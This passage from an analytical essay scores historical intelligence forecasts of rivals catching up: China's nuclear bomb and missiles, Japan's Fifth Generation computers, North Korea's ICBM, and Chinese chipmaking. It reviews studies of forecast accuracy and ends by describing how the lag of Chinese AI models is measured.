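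That evidence came in 1963, when spy-plane photographs showed a small reactor at Baotou. In the CIA's *Communist China's Advanced Weapons Program* (1963), the agencies wrote that China had begun a more ambitious programme than they had thought likely. They now said China could test a plutonium bomb by early 1964. Burr quotes a State Department official who called this "the most optimistic plausible view" and said most of the agencies' representatives privately expected slower progress.

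#### The estimate of August 1964

In early August 1964 a US satellite photographed a site near Lop Nur, in China's western desert, with a 325-foot tower, bunkers and places for instruments. US intelligence agencies recognised it as a nuclear test site that could be ready in about two months, but judged in the CIA's *The Chances of an Imminent Communist Chinese Nuclear Explosion* (1964) that, on balance, China would not test a bomb until after the end of the year.

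The agencies gave more weight to the Baotou reactor than to the test site. The reactor was still under construction in September 1963, so they thought it had started in late 1963 at the earliest and more probably in early 1964. They estimated that China would then need at least 18 months, and more likely two years, to have a bomb ready, which put the earliest possible test in mid-1965. An unknown second reactor could have supplied the plutonium sooner. The agencies thought this unlikely, although they had photographed only about half of the places with suitable terrain.

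The agencies admitted that it was "incongruous" to prepare a test site without a bomb to test. They suggested that Chinese weapons programmes often developed unevenly and that the builders had allowed extra time because Lop Nur was remote. ORE's analysts had explained away the Bitterfeld calcium in 1947 for a similar reason. In both cases, the analysts believed that the rival was short of bomb material.

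In September the Soviet ambassador told a US official that China could test a bomb at almost any time. CIA analysts still thought the evidence pointed to a date after 1964, unless China had a reactor they had not found. The State Department was less sure, and on 29 September Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, announced that a Chinese test might come in the near future. The public therefore had more warning than before the Soviet bomb or Sputnik.

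On 15 October, the day before China tested the bomb, the CIA's scientific office withdrew the August judgment. In *Estimated Imminence of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, Chamberlain (1964) reported that the Baotou reactor had enough electric power by March 1963 and might have started earlier than the agencies had believed. He now thought a test could come at any time and would come within six to eight months.

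The reactor's start date turned out not to matter, because the bomb used uranium-235 and not plutonium. An Air Force unit discovered this by analysing the radioactive debris. Burr writes that the uranium came from the Lanzhou plant, which the analysts had dismissed. Even after the test, they doubted that the plant had been running long enough. In the CIA's *Communist China's Advanced Weapons Program* (1965), they guessed that China had only partly enriched the uranium at Lanzhou and had finished enriching it with electromagnets.

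The agencies' mistake about the material could have had serious consequences, because US officials were considering an attack on China's nuclear plants. In April 1964 Robert Johnson, a State Department analyst, advised against it, partly because US intelligence was too poor to ensure that an attack would hit everything important, so China might test a bomb anyway. His concern was justified, because the agencies thought Baotou was the only source of material for an early test, and destroying it would not have stopped the bomb.

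### China's hydrogen bomb and missiles

In April 1962 the agencies judged, in a single sentence with no separate reasons, that China could not have a hydrogen bomb by the end of the decade. In February 1965 they thought China was unlikely to develop a deliverable one "for several years". But according to the Nautilus Institute's *1966 CINCPAC China Assessment* (2000), China made its first two attempts at thermonuclear weapons in 1966 and successfully tested a hydrogen bomb in June 1967.

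In 1969, the agencies judged in *Communist China's Strategic Weapons Program* that China could already have a few thermonuclear weapons. Their 1962 forecast was therefore wrong even if it referred to usable weapons rather than a test.

China went from an atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb in 32 months. The United States had taken more than seven years, and the Soviet Union had taken more than six to reach a two-stage bomb. If analysts had known the exact date of China's first atomic test and added either interval to it, they would have predicted a hydrogen bomb in 1971 or early 1972. Copying the American timetable had worked fairly well for predicting the first Soviet atomic bomb, but for China's hydrogen bomb it would have given a date much too late.

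The agencies did no better with missiles, though they erred in both directions. In February 1965 they thought China might have a few medium-range missiles ready for deployment in 1967 or 1968. According to *The Chinese Nuclear Weapons Program* (Burr 2000), China began deploying them in the autumn of 1966, but US intelligence did not notice. In May 1968 State Department analysts tried to explain why the deployment seemed late. As late as 1972, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, thought China had never intended to deploy them.

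US officials expected China to have ICBMs much earlier than it did. In October 1964 a Pentagon policy office forecast that by 1975 China would be able to destroy San Francisco, Chicago, New York and Washington. In July 1968 the State Department suggested that China would have ICBMs by the early 1970s. China's first ICBMs did not become operational until 1981.

The table gives scores for these forecasts, all of them official. In the scoring, "early" in a year means 31 March, "the early 1970s" means the end of 1972, and 1981 means the middle of that year.

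| Date of forecast | Forecast | What happened | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1962 | Atomic test in early 1963 at the earliest | October 1964 | 2.7 |
| July 1963 | Atomic test in early 1964 at the earliest | October 1964 | 1.8 |
| August 1964 | Atomic test in mid-1965 at the earliest | October 1964 | 0.17 |
| August 1964 | Atomic test after 1964, on balance | October 1964 | 0.4 or less |
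| April 1962 | No hydrogen bomb before 1970 | June 1967 | 0.67 or less |
| February 1965 | Medium-range missiles possible in 1967 or 1968 | Autumn 1966 | 0.6 |
| October 1964 | ICBMs that could destroy US cities by 1975 | 1981 | 1.6 |
| July 1968 | ICBMs by the early 1970s | 1981 | 2.9 |

The ratios of 2.7 and 1.8 are based on earliest possible dates, so they do not show that the forecasts failed. The US intelligence agencies had a good record on the atomic bomb until August 1964, and even then the test came only eleven weeks before the end of the year, though their reasoning was worse than their dates. Zhan (2007), in *The United States Intelligence Community's Assessment and Forecast of China's Nuclear Weapon*, similarly concludes that the agencies were wrong about the bomb material and underestimated the thermonuclear work but got the outline of the programme right.

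No single correction factor would have improved every forecast about China. Moving all the dates earlier would have improved the forecast of the hydrogen bomb but made the forecasts of ICBMs even worse. In 1968, State Department analysts partly attributed the slow progress on missiles to the political upheaval of the Cultural Revolution, which had seriously interfered with research. Nobody could have foreseen that disruption by studying Chinese industry in 1964.

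### Japan's Fifth Generation computers

In 1982 Japan's trade ministry and the country's main electronics companies began a ten-year project to build a new kind of computer. Previous generations had mainly done calculations. The "fifth generation" was meant to draw conclusions from large stores of facts, using programs written as statements of logic, and eventually to understand ordinary language. Many processors would work on a problem at the same time to make this fast enough.

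Edward Feigenbaum, an AI researcher at Stanford University, and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned in their book *The Fifth Generation* (1983) that Japan's project of the same name could give it the lead in computing. They wanted the United States to set up a national centre in response. This was a private forecast, but governments shared the worry. In 1983 the Pentagon started a large programme of AI research, and Britain started one of its own.

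The Japanese project ended in the early 1990s after spending roughly $400 million. It produced much of the equipment it had planned, including working parallel computers and a language for programming them. But hardly anyone wanted to buy the machines, because ordinary computers had become faster and cheaper. The project also didn't achieve its broader aims for language and reasoning. Later major advances in AI came mostly from neural networks, which learn from examples instead of relying on rules written by people.

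An error ratio would mean little here, because Feigenbaum and McCorduck were warning about leadership of a whole industry rather than a particular event, and Japan stopped pursuing this route to it after about a decade. But the forecast was clearly too fast, because it was based on Japanese companies' recent success in catching up with American ones in cars and memory chips. In those industries, they could see what a successful product looked like and learn to make it better or more cheaply. In the Fifth Generation project, they were trying to get ahead in a field where nobody knew which approach would work, and their success at catching up was weak evidence that they could do this.

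Feigenbaum also stood to gain from his warning, since he had helped found companies that sold AI systems and was asking the government to spend more on his field. He may have been sincere, but a reader in 1983 should have discounted the warning somewhat, as with the Air Force's forecasts of Soviet missiles.

### North Korea's long-range missiles

North Korea first successfully tested an ICBM on 4 July 2017. US agencies had been forecasting such a missile since the early 1990s, and their older forecasts were much better than the one they gave at the start of 2017.

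According to Deseret News' *CIA Says N. Korea Isn't Likely a Nuclear Threat* (1993), the CIA thought North Korea had the technical potential to build, within 15 years, a nuclear missile that could reach the United States, but was unlikely to do so. US intelligence agencies were firmer in the CIA's *Emerging Missile Threats to North America During the Next 15 Years* (1995), judging that by 2010 no country apart from the established nuclear powers would have a missile that could threaten Canada or the 48 contiguous US states.

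The agencies explained why North Korea in particular would struggle. A missile it was already developing might reach parts of Alaska and the far western Hawaiian islands, but North Korea would need new engines and better guidance to reach farther. The agencies thought a country might take ten years or more to develop a guidance system for such a missile on its own, although a determined country could probably buy one within five. They did not expect any country to sell a complete ICBM, and they called foreign help a "wild card" that could make their timelines wrong.

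The forecast was right, since North Korea took nearly 22 years. But the auditing office of the US Congress (GAO, 1996) had criticised the agencies for stating it with complete certainty when their own evidence had gaps. The agencies had not stated their critical assumptions or described less likely outcomes. The result does not refute this criticism, because an overconfident forecaster can be right by luck.

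Two events in 1998 made the forecasts more alarming. In July a congressional commission led by Donald Rumsfeld, a former secretary of defense, concluded that North Korea could build a missile able to reach the United States within about five years of deciding to. This forecast of capability is hard to score because nobody outside North Korea knows when its leaders decided. In August North Korea launched a rocket with a third stage that US intelligence had not known about. The agencies then wrote in *Foreign Missile Developments and the Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States* (1999) that the United States would "most likely" face a North Korean ICBM threat within 15 years.

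WRAL's *U.S. Intelligence Failed to Foresee North Korea's Nuclear Strides*, a New York Times report from January 2018, gives several later forecasts. In 2000 the National Intelligence Council expected North Korea to have a nuclear missile that could hit US cities by 2015. In early 2011 Robert Gates, the secretary of defense, said North Korea was within five years of being able to fire a long-range missile. But in January 2017 US intelligence agencies told the new Trump administration that North Korea would need four years or more. According to one official, their estimates suggested 2020 or even 2022.

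The table counts the test of July 2017 as North Korea's arrival.

| Date of forecast | Forecast | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|
| November 1995 | Not within 15 years | Correct |
| September 1999 | Most likely within 15 years | 1.2 |
| 2000 | Most likely by 2015 | 1.2 |
| Early 2011 | Within five years | 1.3 |
| January 2017 | 2020 | 0.16 |
| January 2017 | 2022 | 0.09 |

The ratios for January 2017 are very small partly because the test came only six months later. The forecast that gave 2020 as the date missed by two and a half years, about as much as the forecast from 1999, even though the older forecasts were harder to make. The agencies' forecasts should have become more accurate as the test approached, but the agencies moved the date from 2015 to 2020 or later.

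#### What misled the analysts in 2017

Senior intelligence officials told the newspaper that two assumptions had been wrong. They had expected North Korea to take about as long as other countries had during the Cold War, although it could draw on modern computer models and foreign experts. They had also misjudged Kim Jong Un, who had taken power in late 2011. His father and grandfather had mostly tested weapons to make a political point, but Kim made a nuclear arsenal one of the state's highest priorities.

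Failed tests had also reassured analysts. In 2016 North Korea launched eight Musudan missiles, and seven blew up or broke apart. Some US officials thought American sabotage was partly responsible. In October 2016 Kim stopped testing the Musudan and switched to a missile with a different engine, which engineers had apparently developed in a parallel programme from an old Soviet design. The new engine worked in a test in May 2017, and two months later North Korea had an ICBM. Analysts had learned very little about the parallel programme from the Musudan's failures, just as they had learned little about Chinese uranium from watching the Baotou reactor.

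The agencies had foreseen that foreign help could matter, but they worried mainly about a government selling missiles or parts. Scientists from the former Soviet Union seem to have provided much of the help as private individuals. One official said their designs would fit on a thumb drive.

A spokesman for the Office of the Director of National Intelligence called it "dead wrong" to suggest that the agencies had not seen the tests coming, and said North Korea's progress was within the range of dates they had given in recent years. His account and the newspaper's could both be correct if the agencies had given an early date as possible and a later one as more likely, but outsiders can't check this without the original estimates. By late July 2017, the Defense Intelligence Agency had taken two years off the consensus forecast, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *U.S. shortens N. Korea's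 ICBM timeline*.

A better defence of the forecast is that a missile test does not prove that a country can hit a city with a nuclear weapon. The warhead also has to survive the heat and stress of falling back through the atmosphere, and North Korea had not clearly shown that its warheads could. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, thought North Korea needed at least two more years and several more tests. If so, the forecast of 2020 was about right. Carnegie Endowment (2018) found mixed evidence on whether the US government believed it faced a credible threat. After a test in November 2017, the secretary of defense said that North Korea could hit basically anywhere in the world, but in January 2018 the CIA's director suggested that the threat was not credible.

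The agencies have no such defence for the hydrogen bomb. In September 2017 North Korea tested a bomb about 15 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, and most analysts came to believe it was a hydrogen bomb. Several former Obama administration officials said they had expected this to take years longer. As with China, forecasters allowed too much time for the step from an atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb.

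### Chinese chipmaking

Forecasts about chips need even more care over what counts as catching up, because engineers can make a few advanced chips long before a factory can make millions at a reasonable cost. The industry labels each generation of manufacturing in nanometres, with smaller numbers for more advanced chips. The most advanced factories print chip patterns with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. ASML has never been allowed to sell these machines to China, so many forecasters treat access to them as China's bottleneck.

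The Chinese government set its own deadlines for chipmaking, which were accurate for reaching a technology but much too early for large-scale production. In 2014 it called for volume production of 14- or 16-nanometre chips by 2020. SMIC, the country's largest contract chipmaker, announced volume production on time in late 2019, but these chips brought in only about 1% of its revenue that quarter. In 2015 planners set a goal of meeting 70% of China's chip demand with domestic production by 2025, and industry estimates put the actual share far below that.

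US officials made the opposite kind of error. In October 2022 the government restricted exports of equipment to keep China from making chips more advanced than about 14 nanometres. But analysts had already found a 7-nanometre SMIC chip in a Bitcoin-mining machine that summer, and in August 2023 the Chinese company Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC. The first phones with such processors had appeared in 2018, so the lag was about five years. Instead of EUV, SMIC used older machines to print each layer in several steps, which is slower and wastes more chips. In September 2023 Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, said she had no evidence that China could make 7-nanometre chips at scale. The phone did not disprove this, because one popular product shows that a factory can make the chips but not what they cost or how many are defective.

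Volume is also hard to measure for AI chips. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of US export controls, told Congress that Huawei would be able to make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Some outside estimates were much higher. Huawei also had a stock of parts made in Taiwan by TSMC, the world's leading chipmaker. Chips assembled from that stock add to China's computing power without showing what Chinese factories can do, so a count of Huawei's sales would not fairly test the forecast.

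It is too early to judge the forecasts about EUV itself. In December 2024 Christophe Fouquet, the head of ASML, said that the ban on EUV exports would leave China 10 to 15 years behind the West. Factories first used EUV for commercial chips in 2019, so with a lag of that length China would do the same between 2029 and 2034. If he meant that China would need another 10 to 15 years, the dates are 2034 to 2039.

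A year later Reuters reported that a Chinese team in Shenzhen had completed a prototype EUV machine in early 2025. The prototype generated the right kind of light but had not made a working chip. According to Reuters, the government wanted it to make one by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Volume production would come later still. ASML took about 18 years to get from its first prototype to commercial chips. China is unlikely to need that long, because its engineers know that the method works and some of them used to work for ASML. But they need mirrors and other parts that only a few foreign companies can make. A forecast of Chinese volume production would probably be too early if it were based only on the prototype, and too late if it were based on ASML's timetable.

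## Studies that score many forecasts at once

Single cases can't show how often intelligence agencies misjudge a rival, so several researchers have scored larger collections of forecasts, most of them about nuclear weapons. Some found that the agencies mostly exaggerated what other countries were doing and others that they mostly underestimated it, in large part because the studies scored different things.

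The agencies were asked for such a score early on. Smith, in *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates*, wrote that trainees always wanted to know how accurate the estimates had been, and that his answer was usually "vague and unconvincing". Counting all the correct judgments gives an easy statement that nothing will change as much weight as the date of a first bomb. If the scorer counts only the important judgments, the result depends on which ones he picks. The agencies mostly just went back over important estimates to find the most significant gaps in their knowledge. Marchio (2016) describes these early "post-mortems" in *How good is your batting average?*

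### Whether a country would seek the bomb

*Learning to Predict Proliferation* (Miller 2022) scored 199 judgments from US estimates written between 1957 and 1966. The judgments concerned intentions, meaning whether a country was seeking nuclear weapons or would seek them, normally within the next ten years. West Germany and Japan came up most often, with 20 judgments each, followed by India with 18 and China with 15.

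Miller counted a judgment as correct if the agencies gave an event more than an even chance and it happened within the period they specified, or if they gave it less than an even chance and it didn't happen. He used an existing dataset to decide whether a country had pursued nuclear weapons. He left out another 54 judgments that were too vague to score because they used words such as "could" or "might".

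By this rule, close to 80% of the judgments were correct, but the rate changed sharply over time, from 38.9% in 1957 to 56% in 1958 and 91.7% in 1960. The counts below are calculated from the percentages in Miller's *Online Appendix for “Learning to Predict Proliferation”*. A false alarm is a prediction of a weapons effort that did not happen, and a miss is a failure to predict one that did.

| Years | Judgments | Correct | False alarms | Misses |
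|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957–58 | 43 | 21 (49%) | 18 | 4 |
| 1960–66 | 156 | 135 (87%) | 8 | 13 |

In the 1950s the agencies would have done better by always predicting that the country would not seek nuclear weapons, which would have been right 58% of the time. The same rule would have been right 64% of the time in the 1960s, but by then the agencies did much better than that. Their errors were also no longer mainly false alarms. When a country was seeking weapons, or was going to, they failed to say so in 13 of 56 judgments, or nearly a quarter.

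Scorers can disagree about whether a judgment was a false alarm, depending on where they draw the line between interest in nuclear weapons and pursuit of them. Sweden, for example, had plans for nuclear weapons in these years but never built any. When Miller used a different dataset to decide which countries had pursued weapons, the overall rate fell slightly, to 75%, and the improvement after 1958 remained.

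#### Calibration

Counting correct judgments ignores the difference between "probably" and "certainly", but calibration takes it into account. Forecasters are well calibrated if events they give a 75% chance happen about 75% of the time, and likewise for every other percentage. The estimates rarely contained numbers, so a scorer first has to translate most of their wording into percentages. The appendix gives calibration results for the most common percentages.

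| Chance the agencies gave | Came true, 1957–58 | Came true, 1960–66 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 of 1 | 3 of 35 (9%) |
| 20% | 0 of 3 | 4 of 25 (16%) |
| 75% | 6 of 17 (35%) | 25 of 33 (76%) |
| 95% | 4 of 5 (80%) | 9 of 11 (82%) |
| 100% | 6 of 14 (43%) | 29 of 31 (94%) |

In the 1950s, fewer than half of the events the agencies called certain happened. In the 1960s, events they gave a 75% chance happened almost exactly 75% of the time, though the agencies were still slightly overconfident when they gave very high or very low probabilities.

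Good calibration doesn't require much knowledge. About 36% of the judgments in the 1960s concerned a weapons effort that did occur, so a forecaster who gave every country a 36% chance would have been perfectly calibrated without distinguishing West Germany from China. Researchers therefore often use the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated chance and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better, and always saying 50% gives a score of 0.25. For the countries that US intelligence had picked out in 1958 for closer study, the agencies' score improved from 0.52 to 0.065.

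#### Why the estimates improved

Miller concludes that the agencies learned from their early failures. They improved much more on the target countries than on the others, as we would expect if analysts had paid those countries more attention. Miller also cites a 1960 CIA review of the agencies' 1958 estimate on the subject.

His appendix gives reasons to doubt several other explanations. President Kennedy made the spread of nuclear weapons a higher priority, but he took office in 1961, after the estimates had improved. The United States began using Corona photographic satellites in mid-1959, but they concentrated on countries such as China and India, whereas the estimates improved for Japan and US allies in Europe. The membership of the board of senior officials responsible for the estimates also changed little between 1958 and 1960.

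But the agencies may have learned only to stop expecting friendly, rich countries to build bombs. Belgium, Canada, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Sweden and West Germany each drew at least two false alarms in the 1950s, so they account for at least 14 of the 18. That one lesson would have removed most of the errors, but it would not have helped analysts much with a hostile country that was determined to build a bomb.

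#### What happens when the time frame is narrower

The ten-year period makes the score a poor test of dates. If the agencies wrote in 1957 that a country would probably start a weapons programme within ten years, the judgment counts as correct whether the country started in 1958 or 1966.

Miller's appendix compares judgments that gave a more specific time frame than the usual ten years with the rest, adjusting for the period and for features of the country such as its alliances and form of government. The more specific judgments were about 34 percentage points less likely to be correct. The margin of error is wide, roughly 11 to 56 points, but even the low end is a substantial drop. The result doesn't show whether the agencies expected things to happen too early or too late.

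### How far a country had got

The political scientist Alex Bollfrass compared US, British, and East and West German intelligence on nuclear programmes and judged the agencies more favourably. He wrote in Good Authority that US and British estimates were correct well over 90% of the time, while continental European agencies were wrong half the time. He also found that underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates since the 1960s.

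The research comes from his 2017 doctoral dissertation, *The Half-Lives of Others*, which concentrates on estimates of the West German, Chinese, Indian, Argentine and Pakistani programmes. In the article he doesn't give the number of estimates or say which agencies the ten-to-one ratio covers. The continental Europeans could have supplied many of the underestimates if it covers all the agencies, but if it covers only the Americans and British, it could rest on very few errors. If 11 of 200 estimates were wrong, for instance, ten would be underestimates and one an overestimate, and rescoring two or three cases would change the ratio a great deal.

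Bollfrass found that agencies did worse on large programmes and on those that imported much of their technology, and better where international inspectors were present. The result for imports surprised him, since foreign purchases ought to be easier to trace.

#### India and Argentina

Bollfrass's later article, *Separating isotope facts from fallacies*, shows how he scored individual estimates. He compared US, British and West German assessments of India and Argentina from the 1960s to the 1980s. He included only complete assessments that an intelligence service or other government body had written for senior leaders, which ruled out most day-to-day reporting.

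India exploded its first nuclear device in May 1974 and described it as peaceful. India probably could not deliver a nuclear weapon until around 1990.

| Date | Forecast about India | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| October 1964 | US: better than even chance of a decision to develop weapons within a few years; about a dozen weapons possible by 1970 | No such arsenal for another two decades |
| July 1965 | Britain: a test possible 12–18 months after a decision | Work on a device restarted in 1972; test in May 1974 |
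| April 1966 | US: a test possible within a year of a decision | The same |
| 1969 | Britain: no nuclear capability within five years | Test five years and four months later |
| August 1972 | US: roughly even chance of a test in the next several years | Test 21 months later |

Most forecasts of how fast India could move were too fast. If the restart of work in 1972 counts as the decision, India needed between 16 and 29 months. The error ratio is then between 0.9 and 2.4 for the British forecast of 1965 and at least 1.3 for the American one of 1966. India would probably have needed longer if it had decided in 1965, since by 1972 its scientists had done theoretical work on the design.

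Forecasts of what India would choose to do erred in the other direction. Bollfrass counts the British forecast of 1969 as literally correct, because India tested four months after the forecast's five-year period ended. But the British had also promised policymakers six months' warning of an atmospheric test, unless it was a mere demonstration, and neither they nor US intelligence gave any warning in 1974. After the test, US intelligence reversed its view and judged that India would more likely than not build nuclear weapons and might have started already, which overestimated how soon India would do so.

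Argentina never built a bomb and probably never meant to. US and British analysts were mostly right about that, although Argentina was secretly building a uranium enrichment plant from 1978. Bollfrass scores the British assessments of 1980 as accurate about Argentine intentions, though their writers didn't know about the plant. If Argentina had wanted a bomb, the same ignorance could have led to a serious underestimate.

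Across both countries, he found that clear overestimates were a minority and tended to occur when analysts expected an arms race, as they did with India after China's test in October 1964. More information did not by itself make the assessments more accurate.

#### Counting by country

Alexander Montgomery-Amo, a political scientist at Reed College, found overestimates more often. Koch reported in *Weapons grade* (2010) that Montgomery-Amo had examined US intelligence on 16 countries that had sought the bomb or seemed to have, from wartime Germany to Iraq in the 1990s. The United States had overestimated the capabilities of nine of them. *Misunderestimation* (2006), a conference paper that also covers 16 countries, concludes that overestimates were much more common than underestimates or correct estimates, mainly because existing policy distorted the analysis. In 2014 Montgomery and Adam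 Mount published "Misestimation", an article on the same failures.

One of the nine was North Korea. In the early 2000s, as relations worsened, US analysts warned that it was enriching uranium with centrifuges, and in 2010 Montgomery-Amo considered the warning dubious. That November, North Korea showed visiting American scientists a plant that it said contained 2,000 centrifuges. The plant doesn't prove that the warning was right about the programme's size or timing, but it makes the warning much harder to count as a simple overestimate, and a scorer who finished a year later might have reported a different total.

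### Whether analysts tell presidents what they believe

Policy could also distort estimates through analysts' careers. *Politicization of Intelligence Reporting*, a paper by the Cambridge economist Latham, tests this on US Cold War reports about the Soviet nuclear arsenal. Latham compared the reports' numbers with more reliable estimates published after the Cold War and checked whether the errors depended on who was president.

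He starts from a simple model in which a president cannot see the true state of the Soviet threat, so he judges his intelligence director partly by whether the reports seem plausible. If the president already thinks the threat is serious, a report that it is serious makes the director look competent. A director who wants to keep his job therefore has a reason to slant his reports towards the president's view, even if the president wants the truth.

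Latham measured how hawkish each president was by using a computer to compare the words in the president's defence speeches with those of the most liberal and most conservative members of Congress. He used only speeches from before the president had access to secret intelligence, so the intelligence could not have shaped them. He found that more hawkish presidents received higher estimates of Soviet forces relative to the true numbers. The effect was stronger for longer-term forecasts, where analysts can skew a number more easily and are less likely to be caught.

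The result still held when Latham allowed for changes of CIA director and for the state of relations between the two countries. But only nine presidents held office during the Cold War, and each served in particular circumstances. He accepts that he can't completely rule out that tense relations produced both hawkish presidents and inflated reports.

If he is right, estimates can err in either direction, depending on what the leader already believes. Truman's belief that the Soviets would never build a bomb would then have encouraged late dates. But the CIA's analysts also had figures for uranium ore that pointed to a late date, so it is hard to know whether Truman's opinion made any difference.

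### Overconfidence among officials

Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, surveyed 1,894 officials, both military officers and civilians, from more than forty NATO allies and partners at four institutions for advanced military education. Each official read 30 to 40 statements and estimated the chance that each was true, which produced 63,130 answers. Most statements were about current facts, such as whether NATO spends more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Others were forecasts, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022.

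Statements that the officials gave a 90% chance of being true were true only 57% of the time, and those they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. Even when they claimed complete certainty, they were wrong in more than a quarter of cases. Their average Brier score was 0.28, worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% to everything. The statements they thought more likely were true more often, so they did know something, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit. Ninety-six percent of them would have scored better by being less certain about every answer.

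The officials were no better when they expressed probabilities in words. Statements they called "almost certain" were true 68% of the time. They were even more overconfident in their forecasts than in their judgments of fact, though the forecasting questions may have been harder. Two minutes of reading about the mistakes of earlier groups improved the average score from 0.291 to 0.274, almost entirely by making people more cautious.

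Friedman also found that officials were too ready to accept whatever statement he gave them. He asked some of them for the chance that the militant group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others for the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The two averages should have added up to 100%, but across 280 such pairs they added up to 110%.

This tendency can make officials expect a rival to catch up too soon or too late, depending on the wording of the question. An official who considers the statement "the rival will have the bomb by 1953" will tend to overestimate its probability. If he considers "our monopoly will last until 1953" instead, the same tendency will lead him to expect the rival to take longer. US officials in the late 1940s could have framed the problem either way.

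The survey measured quick, individual answers, while agencies take much longer over a written estimate. Friedman cites research that found less overconfidence in written intelligence. David Mandel and Alan Barnes scored 1,514 forecasts by Canadian analysts who covered the Middle East and found them underconfident: the analysts were right more often than their stated odds implied. Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner scored 99 US forecasts and found overconfidence on some subjects and underconfidence on others. Official estimates are therefore not necessarily as overconfident as the answers in Friedman's survey.

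Friedman's findings are still relevant to catch-up forecasts, because overconfident people give ranges that are too narrow, ruling out plausible dates. In December 1947 the CIA's analysts considered a Soviet bomb almost certainly impossible before 1951. An analyst who knew these findings might have kept the same central date but been slower to rule out a bomb in 1949.

### Why the results differ

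The table sets these results beside Wohlstetter's count of US forecasts of Soviet weapons, which were nearly all too low.

| Source | What the researcher scored | Sample | Main direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miller | Whether countries sought nuclear weapons, or would | 199 US judgments, 1957–66 | False alarms in the 1950s, slightly more misses than false alarms in the 1960s |
| Good Authority | Assessments of nuclear programmes | US, British and other European estimates | Underestimates since the 1960s |
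| Koch | US views of countries' nuclear capabilities | 16 countries | Overestimates in nine |
| Latham | Size of the Soviet nuclear arsenal | US reports in the Cold War | Higher under hawkish presidents |
| Wohlstetter | Future numbers of Soviet missiles and bombers | 51 US forecasts, 1962–72 | Underestimates |
| Friedman | Stated certainty about many subjects | 63,130 survey answers | Overconfidence and a tendency to accept statements |

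Part of the disagreement comes from mixing intentions with capabilities. An agency can wrongly believe that Sweden wants a bomb and also underestimate how quickly Sweden could build one. Miller would record a false alarm, while someone scoring forecasts of Swedish technology would record an underestimate. Analysts may also have tended to infer intentions from capabilities because they had much more information about capabilities. According to the CIA's *Watching the Bear*, nearly all the intelligence effort on the Soviet Union went to capabilities, and analysts often just assumed what the Soviets intended. If analysts treated other countries the same way, any country with an advanced nuclear industry would look to them like a future nuclear power.

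This can't explain why Montgomery-Amo and Bollfrass disagree, since both looked at how far programmes had got. But Montgomery-Amo gave each country one verdict, while Bollfrass scored each estimate, so a country with twenty good estimates and one alarming one could affect the two totals quite differently. Montgomery-Amo's sample also goes back to the 1940s and includes countries such as Libya and Iraq that tried and failed to build a bomb, which adds overestimates because any date predicted for their first bomb turns out to be too early.

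Miller's 80% and Bollfrass's 90% differ partly because they treated vague judgments differently. Miller excluded them, while Bollfrass sometimes gave credit for them, describing a US estimate of India from April 1966 as "vague but accurate". Bollfrass also notes that West German intelligence offered so little analysis that it could hardly be wrong. Counting all of Miller's vague judgments as correct would have raised his overall rate from 78% to 83%, and his rate for 1960–66 from 87% to about 89%, even though the agencies would have known no more.

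Researchers can also score only the forecasts that governments have released. A West German intelligence study of India's nuclear programme, written in July 1972, less than two years before the Indian test, is still secret. The public record has no US assessment of the programme between late 1974 and June 1981. Governments may withhold estimates that would embarrass them, which would make their agencies look more accurate than they were, or estimates that relied on their best sources, which would make the agencies look less accurate. Nobody outside government can tell which effect is larger.

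### Dating a rival that is trying

None of these researchers measured how far predicted catch-up dates usually miss. That error matters most for a catch-up forecast, because a leader that knows a follower is trying to match it needs to know when the follower will succeed. Miller scored predictions of whether countries would seek weapons. Wohlstetter and Latham compared numbers of weapons, and the officials Friedman studied answered questions on many subjects. Bollfrass and Montgomery-Amo came closer, but they reported whether estimates were too high or too low, without converting the errors into months or years.

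An agency can do well by Miller's rule and have a poor error ratio, or the reverse. Suppose it writes in 2000 that ten rivals, all known to be working on a missile, will probably have one by 2010, and all ten succeed in 2002. Every forecast is right by Miller's rule, but the error ratio is 0.2 if 2010 was the agency's central date. If the agency instead says 2005 and all ten succeed in 2006, every forecast is wrong by Miller's rule, even though the error ratio is 1.2 and most governments would have been glad to have such a forecast.

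Bollfrass writes in Good Authority that US intelligence underestimated Pakistan's and North Korea's ability to get nuclear weapons, even though both countries made little secret of wanting them. This is one clue about rivals that are openly trying, and it fits the Soviet atomic bomb. But two countries are too few to establish a pattern, and he cites them as exceptions to the rule that public statements help analysts.

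A proper study would collect every dated forecast about rivals known to be trying to match a leader, including rivals that never succeeded, and record how long each forecast allowed and how long the rival took. It would still have few independent cases. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, and the first had nobody to catch up with. Hundreds of forecasts about the other eight would repeat many of the same assumptions, so the margin of error would be much wider than for the same number of independent forecasts.

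## Forecasts and measurements of how far follower AI developers lag

On most broad tests in 2026, the best Chinese AI models were about four to eight months behind the best American models on release. Outside researchers can measure this lag directly by giving the same tests to models released by companies in both countries. Forecasts of the lag have been less reliable, with some well-known ones greatly overestimating it and others greatly underestimating it.

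Many of the measurements cover open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. People can use closed models only through services the developer controls. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed, so the lag of open-weight models is a rough guide to China's lag.

### How to measure an AI lag

A researcher takes the follower's score on a set of tests, finds the date the leader first released a model that scored at least as high, and subtracts that date from the follower's release date.

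A single test is a poor basis for this, because models soon get nearly everything right on an old test and nearly everything wrong on a very hard one. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, therefore combines many tests into its Capabilities Index. The index treats models like students taking exams of different difficulty. In the simplest version of the method, each model has one level of ability, each question has one level of difficulty, and

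chance of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

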